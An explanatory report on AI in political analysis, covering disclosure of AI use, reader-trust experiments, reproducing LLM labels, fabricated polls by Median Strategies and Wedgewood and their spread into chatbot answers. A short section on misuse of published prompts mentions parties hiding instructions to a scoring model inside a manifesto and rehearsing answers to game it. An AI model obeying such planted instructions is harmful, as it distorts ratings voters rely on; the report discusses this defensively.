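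The Associated Press rule is also hard to apply to coding. Reviewing all 10,000 labels would cancel the savings from using AI, so it is more practical to review a random sample. Even for ordinary articles, an exemption that relies on human review makes sense only if editors have time to do it. Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, which draws on the accounts of 20 media managers, describes human oversight as increasingly under pressure.

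### How often people disclose AI use

Nobody appears to have counted how often political analysts disclose AI use. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of text, where disclosure is rare. Researchers studying American newspapers examined 200 flagged articles by hand and found that 96.5 percent of the authors and 94 percent of the publishers had disclosed no AI use.

Election campaigns disclose even less. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, searched for the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 candidates for US office from 2023 to 2025. Detectors flagged 7.6 percent of the texts and 6.1 percent of the images as AI-generated. The researchers found one disclosure on the websites, which did not specify the AI content it referred to. They found none in a random sample of 505 X posts with flagged images. About half the states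 have laws on AI in elections, but nearly all cover only materially deceptive content, so omitting a disclosure was probably legal in most cases.

The detector's false positives weaken the result for images. The researchers tested it on 340 images that an earlier study had classified, half of them as AI-generated. It flagged about 18 of the other 170, roughly one in ten. At that rate, it would flag more than the 6.1 percent they found even in a collection with no AI images, so many of the 505 posts may have had nothing to disclose. The text detector has performed better in independent tests.

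Suvanto and colleagues trained a detector on parliamentary texts from before 2021 and AI-written versions of them, then ran it on newer parliamentary texts. It flagged at least one paragraph in 2.4 percent of the UK Parliament's written statements from 2021 and in 15.5 percent of those from the first four months of 2026. In Swedish parliamentary motions, the share rose from 1.0 percent in the 2021–22 session to 9.4 percent in 2025–26. The early figures predate ChatGPT, so they measure false alarms, and the rise since then is many times larger than those false-alarm rates.

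The researchers searched all these texts for terms such as "AI", "ChatGPT" and "language model", read the matches and found no disclosure. Because the terms were English words and product names, they could have missed a disclosure in Swedish. The IPU's advice was more than a year old by then, but it is not binding.

### How readers react

One reason for the silence may be that disclosure can reduce trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

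The amount of detail also matters. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), people read short news articles that AI had edited or largely written. Everyone first read articles without a notice. One group then saw a one-line notice above each article. The other saw a longer notice that described the AI's role, confirmed that a person had reviewed the text and gave an address for reporting errors. The final analysis covered 34 people.

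| | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Source checks per political article | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Trust in political articles barely changed, and readers who saw the detailed notices checked the articles' sources more often. Disclosure should have this effect, because it prompts people to examine a claim before they accept it. A publisher would worry more about the fall in subscriptions.

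These results are tentative. The participants came from around one research campus. Everyone saw the articles without a notice first, so some of the change may come from tiredness or practice. Interest in the topic was the most common reason people gave for checking a source. The detailed notices described a process but gave no evidence of accuracy, so the experiment can't show how readers would react to an error rate.

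The one-line notice had a different drawback. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) found through eye tracking that people who saw a one-line notice looked at the text longer and moved their eyes more than people who saw no notice or a detailed one. They knew AI had been involved but not how, so they apparently searched the text for clues.

Lower trust is sometimes the right result of disclosure. If readers learn that nobody checked an AI's labels and then doubt a ten-point gap between the parties based on those labels, the disclosure has worked. Disclosure does harm when a careful newsroom that reports its AI use loses readers to a careless one that doesn't. *KI-skam kan gjøre journalistikken mindre åpen* (Vold et al., 2026) argues that judging journalists' independence by the number of AI-written words will make them ashamed of using AI, and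 so less open about it. Readers of political analysis would do better to ask what the AI did and how large its errors were.

### The objection that nobody reads disclosures

Mandatory disclosure is of little direct use to readers who skip it. In *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, Prajod (2026) warns that people may scroll past a long notice and assume from its presence that the outlet is being open with them. The notice would then work as a "dark pattern", a design that misleads its users. In the experiment, six of the 40 people recruited missed or skipped the notice at least once, even though it was at the top of the page and they had been told to read it. Prajod and colleagues left these six out of the analysis, so their results describe only people who read the notices. Some of the remaining participants compared long notices to the cookie statements that people accept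 unread.

A disclosure can protect even people who never read it. A rival party's staff, a competing pollster or a statistician may read it and publicise a fault, as critics did in the Axios case. Disclosure can also change the work. The task force wants researchers to plan for it from the start, and a newsroom that knows it must describe its checks has a reason to carry some out. A vague statement such as "our journalists reviewed the results" provides neither benefit, because experts can't test it and it doesn't commit the newsroom to any specific check.

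The design can help ordinary readers too. About two-thirds of the participants said they preferred the detailed notice, and eight of the 11 who preferred one line suggested a version that would let them open the details. A short notice that expands on the same page would also meet AAPOR's requirement to keep the information easy to reach. Other suggestions suit political analysis less well. A general page about an outlet's use of AI can't give the error rates of one study, and a bar showing that an article is "30 percent AI" would mean little for the adverts, where AI labelled everything and people wrote the text.

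Even a good disclosure may protect voters very little in a small race. If a local paper publishes an AI summary of town council candidates, it may have no rival pollster or statistician among its readers, and the campaigns may be too small to check the summary. An editor should therefore compare the whole summary with the candidates' own statements before publishing it.

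## Opening methods and data, and correcting errors

Readers can check analysts' description of their work only if the analysts also release their methods and data. Two American firms published invented polls in 2026. The main poll trackers ignored one, which gave almost no account of its methods. The other described its methods convincingly, and its numbers stayed in major averages until someone examined its raw data.

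### What to release

Full access to a piece of AI political analysis consists of seven things:

- the codebook
- the prompts, word for word, including any standing instructions
- the model version and its settings
- the raw outputs, meaning every reply the model gave before anyone cleaned or corrected it
- the validation sample, with each coder's original labels
- the analysis code that turns the labels into published figures
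- the data, after the researcher has removed names and anything else that could identify a person.

Raw outputs matter because an analyst can alter answers before reporting the results. In August 2026, FiftyPlusOne reported that a small pollster, The Public Sentiment Institute, had admitted to doing this in a Florida primary poll. The firm found Jay Collins's support implausibly high, so it reassigned some of his supporters to James Fishback, whose campaign had paid the firm for polling two months earlier. The poll greatly overstated Fishback's support. Anyone who could compare the original answers with the final file would have seen the change.

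AAPOR's code requires researchers to provide some information within 30 days of a request, even though they don't have to publish it with their results. This includes how they trained and supervised coders, any machine learning used in the coding, the number of people behind each subgroup figure, and enough detail for others to replicate their statistical models. Members should also give access to their datasets on request, but they may hold the data for up to a year to finish their own analysis first. If the data will never become available, whoever commissioned the research must explain why.

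These deadlines are too long for elections. If someone had asked for a model's details on 10 October 2026, the pollster could have waited until 9 November, six days after the midterms, to reply, and could have withheld the data until the autumn of 2027. A newsroom that publishes an AI rating before a vote should release the materials with it, so that other analysts have time to find mistakes.

### Why a rerun can give different answers

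Even an outsider who has all seven items may not get the same labels. Most newsrooms use proprietary models that run on the maker's servers, and the maker can withdraw a version at any time. The 2024 study that scored presidential debates used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic retired from its own service in October 2025. While a version is available, its answers can vary even at a temperature of zero because of the rounding effects that Thinking Machines traced.

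A rerun can confirm a finding without reproducing every label. Suppose 300 of the newsroom's 10,000 adverts, 150 from each party, are so ambiguous that the model is equally likely to label them as attacks or not. A second run would change about 150 labels, but in both directions, so each party's share of attacks would usually move by less than 0.2 points. Replacing the model is riskier because a new version may label all the ambiguous adverts the same way. If it labelled all 150 of party A's as attacks instead of half, that party's share would rise by 1.5 points.

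The newsroom saves each of the model's replies as it arrives, with the advert's number, the time and the version name that the company's system returned. Anyone with this file can then recalculate the published shares without using the model. The file can't prove that the model gave those replies, so an outsider may still want to rerun a few hundred adverts while that version is available.

Anyone can download and keep the files of an open-weight model, so critics don't lose access if its developer withdraws it. The study that swapped the names of Spanish party leaders used an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, so a critic can run the same files years later, with only small differences between computers. If a proprietary model is more accurate, the newsroom can publish both its results and those of an open-weight model, so that critics can repeat at least the second analysis.

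Labelling the same adverts several times shows how stable the labels are. If the model has a 60 percent chance of calling an advert an attack, five runs will produce differing labels about 91 percent of the time (1 − 0.6⁵ − 0.4⁵), so five runs are enough to find most of the ambiguous adverts. The newsroom should run these repeats at the model's usual temperature, since a temperature of zero hides most of the uncertainty. It should also repeat some of them weeks later to catch unannounced model updates.

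### The package for the advert project

The newsroom that compared the two parties' adverts could release these files:

| File | Contents | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Codebook | The definition of an attack, the rules for borderline cases and earlier drafts | Whether the definition suits one party's style |
| Prompts | All five prompts, with the dates of use | Whether the wording hints at an answer |
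| Model record | The three models' versions, settings and access route | Whether a rerun gives similar shares |
| Raw outputs | 150,000 replies, from 15 combinations of model and prompt | Whether the newsroom picked a convenient combination |
| Validation sample | 690 adverts with both coders' labels, the settled label and the model's | The error rates for each party |
| Analysis code | The script that calculates and corrects the shares | The arithmetic |
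| Advert list | A link, date, party and transcript for each advert | Missing or duplicated adverts |

No voters took part, so the newsroom has little to remove beyond the two journalists' names. If copyright prevents it from republishing the transcripts, it can supply the links and the program that made the transcripts. It should put the package in a public archive that records the date, and save later changes as new versions without overwriting the original.

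With these files, a critic can make a specific objection. Party B's staff could look up the 50 sampled adverts from party A that the model labelled as attacks but the coders did not, and argue that ten of them were attacks. If the newsroom agreed, its estimate for party A would rise from 28.6 to 31.4 percent. Party A would then lead by about two points, still well within the margin of error.

### Median Strategies

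In August 2026, an unknown firm called Median Strategies posted at least three invented polls, on races in Wisconsin, Nevada and Los Angeles. The Los Angeles poll showed Mayor Karen Bass ahead by about 12 points. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that Bass cited it as evidence that the campaign was "gaining momentum" and that the California Post covered it. A few days later, the firm admitted to the Los Angeles Times that it had made up the results and called the project a "short-term social experiment".

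The New York Times, Real Clear Politics and FiftyPlusOne had all left the polls out of their databases. Median had not said who ran the firm, and its account of the Wisconsin poll left out the source of its voter list and the name of the company that contacted some respondents. The Times and FiftyPlusOne asked for more information and got no reply.

This check kept out a misleading number. Median had put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026). Crowley won by half a point.

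After Median's admission, AAPOR (2026) advised journalists to ask pollsters about their methods, especially when results are surprising. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, told Peoples and colleagues that such checks are weak because Median could have invented plausible answers. Another firm had been inventing answers since June.

### Wedgewood Polls

When FiftyPlusOne asked Wedgewood Polls who was behind it, the firm gave two names. FiftyPlusOne confirmed that one belonged to someone with polling experience and reviewed the firm's method statement in detail (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026, *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*). Wedgewood also answered the New York Times' questions about sampling, weighting and funding. The Times went on to cite about 15 of the firm's polls, Greene reports. Real Clear Politics left the firm out because it had a makeshift website,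 no staff list and no track record.

In October, Wedgewood released a Mississippi poll that put the Republican senator only four points ahead, hours after a prominent forecaster had rated the race slightly less safe for Republicans. The timing made FiftyPlusOne suspicious, so it asked for the raw data, which Wedgewood sent on 15 October. FiftyPlusOne then spent $900 on a poll of its own with the same questions and the same online supplier, to see what a genuine file looked like. Clement (2026), in *Another fraudulent pollster is out of business*, describes the differences:

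- Wedgewood's sample matched the state's population too neatly for a volunteer panel without quotas. It was 67 percent white, whereas the genuine sample was 48 percent white and 48 percent Black before weighting.
- In the genuine file, respondents' ID numbers had nine or ten digits and some contained dashes. Wedgewood's all had nine digits and no dashes.
- A second ID number closely followed the order in which people finished the genuine survey. In Wedgewood's file, it had no connection to the time of completion.

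The second difference is the easiest to quantify. Wedgewood's file had 511 respondents, and FiftyPlusOne put the chance that all of them would have nine-digit IDs at less than 10⁻¹⁷⁰, according to EconoTimes' *Fake Poll Case Raises Questions About U.S. Poll Trackers* (2026). A probability that small follows if about 46 percent of genuine IDs have nine digits and the lengths of the IDs are independent, since 0.46⁵¹¹ is about 10⁻¹⁷².

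FiftyPlusOne asked Wedgewood for comment on 20 October. The firm admitted the same day that it had fabricated almost all of its data, and described the fabrication as an experiment too.

The effect on forecasts was small. Nate Silver, whose model took most of its midterm polls from the Times without a second check, said that removing Wedgewood's data left his averages basically unchanged. But a single poll can matter much more in a primary with few polls. Greenwood (2026) reports in *'It's Misinformation'* that Mallory McMorrow, a Democratic candidate in Michigan, blamed a June Wedgewood poll that showed her in single digits. She said that donations dried up and reporters began calling to ask about her leaving the race, which she later did. Other causes may have contributed, and nobody can now separate their effects from the poll's.

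Nobody has shown that either firm used AI to invent its numbers. But FiftyPlusOne warns that AI tools make it easier to produce bogus documentation as good as a real firm's, and a company could also use them to pass off simulated respondents as real. Raw data don't rule out fraud either, because a forger who has read about this case would know to copy the ID pattern. FiftyPlusOne now intends to meet new pollsters in person or by video, and may examine their data as well. Meetings would have helped with Wedgewood, which named no staff on its website. Pollsters like this, including Wedgewood, had supplied 14 percent of the polls the Times tracked on control of Congress and competitive Senate races.

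### Invented numbers in chatbots' answers

Wedgewood's polls also reached people who never looked at a polling average. The American organisation Innovating for the Public Good, with the consultancy Dewey Square Group, had been asking seven AI platforms, including Google's standard search, common voter questions about 63 competitive races. The organisation's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that 869 of the 151,872 answers collected between 24 July and 20 October quoted a Wedgewood poll. Those 869 answers concerned 15 races and appeared on 83 of the 85 days of collection.

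| Platform | Answers quoting Wedgewood |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 298 |
| ChatGPT | 258 |
| Claude | 147 |
| Perplexity | 79 |
| Google search | 41 |
| Google AI Mode | 33 |
| Gemini | 13 |

That is about 0.6 percent of the answers, but the share was far higher in some races. Of 122 answers that quoted the firm on the Georgia races, 34 presented its poll as the latest survey, and none of those the researchers reviewed questioned the pollster. The monitors took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and submitted them to the platforms on their own, so the counts don't show how many voters saw the figures.

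None of the 869 answers cited Wedgewood's website, but nearly all cited at least one poll-tracking site, so the researchers concluded that the numbers came through those sites. This is plausible, but the citations are weaker evidence for it than they seem. RealClearPolling appears in 261 answers, yet Real Clear Politics says its tracking pages never included Wedgewood. An answer can cite several pages, and a reader checking the number may open one that didn't supply it.

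The count shows why a correction on the original publisher's page is not enough. By October, many tables that Wedgewood didn't control contained copies of the invented polls, and the firm had deleted its own account. The count stops on the day of the admission, so it doesn't show how quickly the platforms dropped the figures.

### Correcting an error

AAPOR's code requires researchers to correct any error in their own work that could affect how people interpret it. They must try in good faith to reach everyone who received the wrong information. If they made the mistake in public, they must correct it in a forum as similar as possible to the original.

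Suppose the newsroom reported, on its front page and in a phone alert, that party A's share of attack adverts was ten points higher, then discovered that the gap came from the model's mistakes. It should publish the correction on the front page and in another phone alert, because a line at the foot of the web page would not meet the standard. It should also put a note at the top of the article with the old figures, the new ones and the cause, and write to the campaigns and outlets that quoted the story. A revision from 29.4 to 29.1 percent needs only an entry in the package's list of changes, because it would not change any reader's conclusion.

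Deleting a post doesn't correct it, because people who saw it may never learn that it was wrong. Bass's campaign deleted its post about the Los Angeles poll. Median posted a notice on its website that its polls "should not be cited", then closed the site. When a source disappears, the outlets that repeated its numbers have to tell their readers, as the Times did in an editor's note.

The code also covers distortions by other people, including partners and clients. If party B quotes the newsroom's uncorrected figures of 40 and 30 percent in a leaflet, the newsroom has to respond, even though its own article was accurate. The code doesn't count differences of interpretation as distortions, so party B may still argue that the newsroom defined attacks too narrowly.

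Poll trackers have to decide whether to delete a bad entry or relabel it. FiftyPlusOne removed The Public Sentiment Institute's polls. It kept those of another firm that may have hidden its political clients, but marked them as partisan, because they explain what the tracker's averages showed at the time. That is a good rule for human readers, but a chatbot reading the table may copy the number and miss the mark. For invented polls, a tracker could keep a line with the firm's name, the dates and the word "withdrawn", but no figures. A chatbot that searches the page would then find the warning without any figures to quote.

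A newsroom can also check whether its correction worked by asking the main chatbots the relevant question a few days later, and report any that still give the wrong figure. Local coverage of the correction may help, since Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that local and regional outlets made up 17 percent of AI platforms' citations, compared with 10.8 percent for national outlets.

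### Trade secrets

Companies that sell simulations or ratings treat their prompts and data as property. AAPOR's code partly supports this by requiring researchers to keep a client's proprietary information confidential unless the client agrees to release it. It also requires them to tell clients beforehand what they will have to disclose if the results become public.

A company can usually let others check a study without exposing its product. It can release the prompts, outputs and code behind the published figure but keep the rest of its system private, or let an independent statistician inspect everything under a confidentiality agreement. If it refuses both, it can still sell the result for private use, but a newsroom should not publish it. Only the maker of a proprietary model can disclose the model itself, so an analyst who uses one has to accept that this part of the study is outside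 their power to disclose.

### Voters' privacy

People may still be identifiable in survey data after their names are removed. A file of 2,000 Americans that lists each person's state, sex, age in six bands, race in five groups and education in four allows 50 × 2 × 6 × 5 × 4, or 12,000, combinations, so many respondents will be the only person in the file with theirs. A neighbour or employer who knows these details could find out how they vote. AAPOR's code tells researchers that, before releasing such data, they should consider what readily available AI tools can do. An LLM could, for example, match someone's written answers to their social media posts.

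To protect respondents' privacy, researchers can replace states with regions, merge small groups and leave out written answers, but these steps may remove the details that expose fraud. If Wedgewood had deleted the ID numbers and completion times as a privacy measure, FiftyPlusOne would have lost its best evidence. Researchers should therefore publish a reduced file and let a few outside auditors examine the full one under a confidentiality agreement. Long interviews, such as those used to build digital twins, often can't be made anonymous. In those cases, researchers should release only the code and summary results, and explain why.

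### Misuse of published prompts

If a campaign knows the prompt an AI model is given to score a debate, its candidate can rehearse answers that will score well. A party could also hide an instruction to the model in the text of its manifesto. Parties can already exploit simpler scoring systems, as a small Finnish party did in 2019 when it had its candidates give identical answers to take advantage of a voting advice formula.

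Publishing the prompt for an analysis of past material creates little risk of gaming, because nobody can change an advert that has already run. For a regular rating, a newsroom can publish each prompt after collecting the texts, then reword it for the next edition and run both versions on the same texts to keep the scores comparable.

Chatbot companies have a better case for holding back the exact text of their safety instructions, because publishing it could help people get around them. They could still publish the rules in plain language so that outsiders can test whether the chatbot follows them. Campaigns should neither write nor publish prompts that find the most effective way to discourage a group from voting.

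### The cost to small organisations

Preparing files takes staff time, and a large party could overwhelm a small newsroom with requests. Releasing all the files at once reduces both problems, since it meets most requests in advance and an analyst who saved files along the way has little left to prepare. Public archives such as Zenodo, run by the physics laboratory CERN, store files for free.

FiftyPlusOne's $900 test would be a serious expense for a local paper, and few local papers employ anyone who writes analysis code. A fair minimum for them is to publish the codebook, the prompt, the model version, the raw labels and the sample that people checked, all of which fit in a spreadsheet and a short text file. If a reporter can't put those together, the paper has no record to defend the finding with and should not publish the figure.
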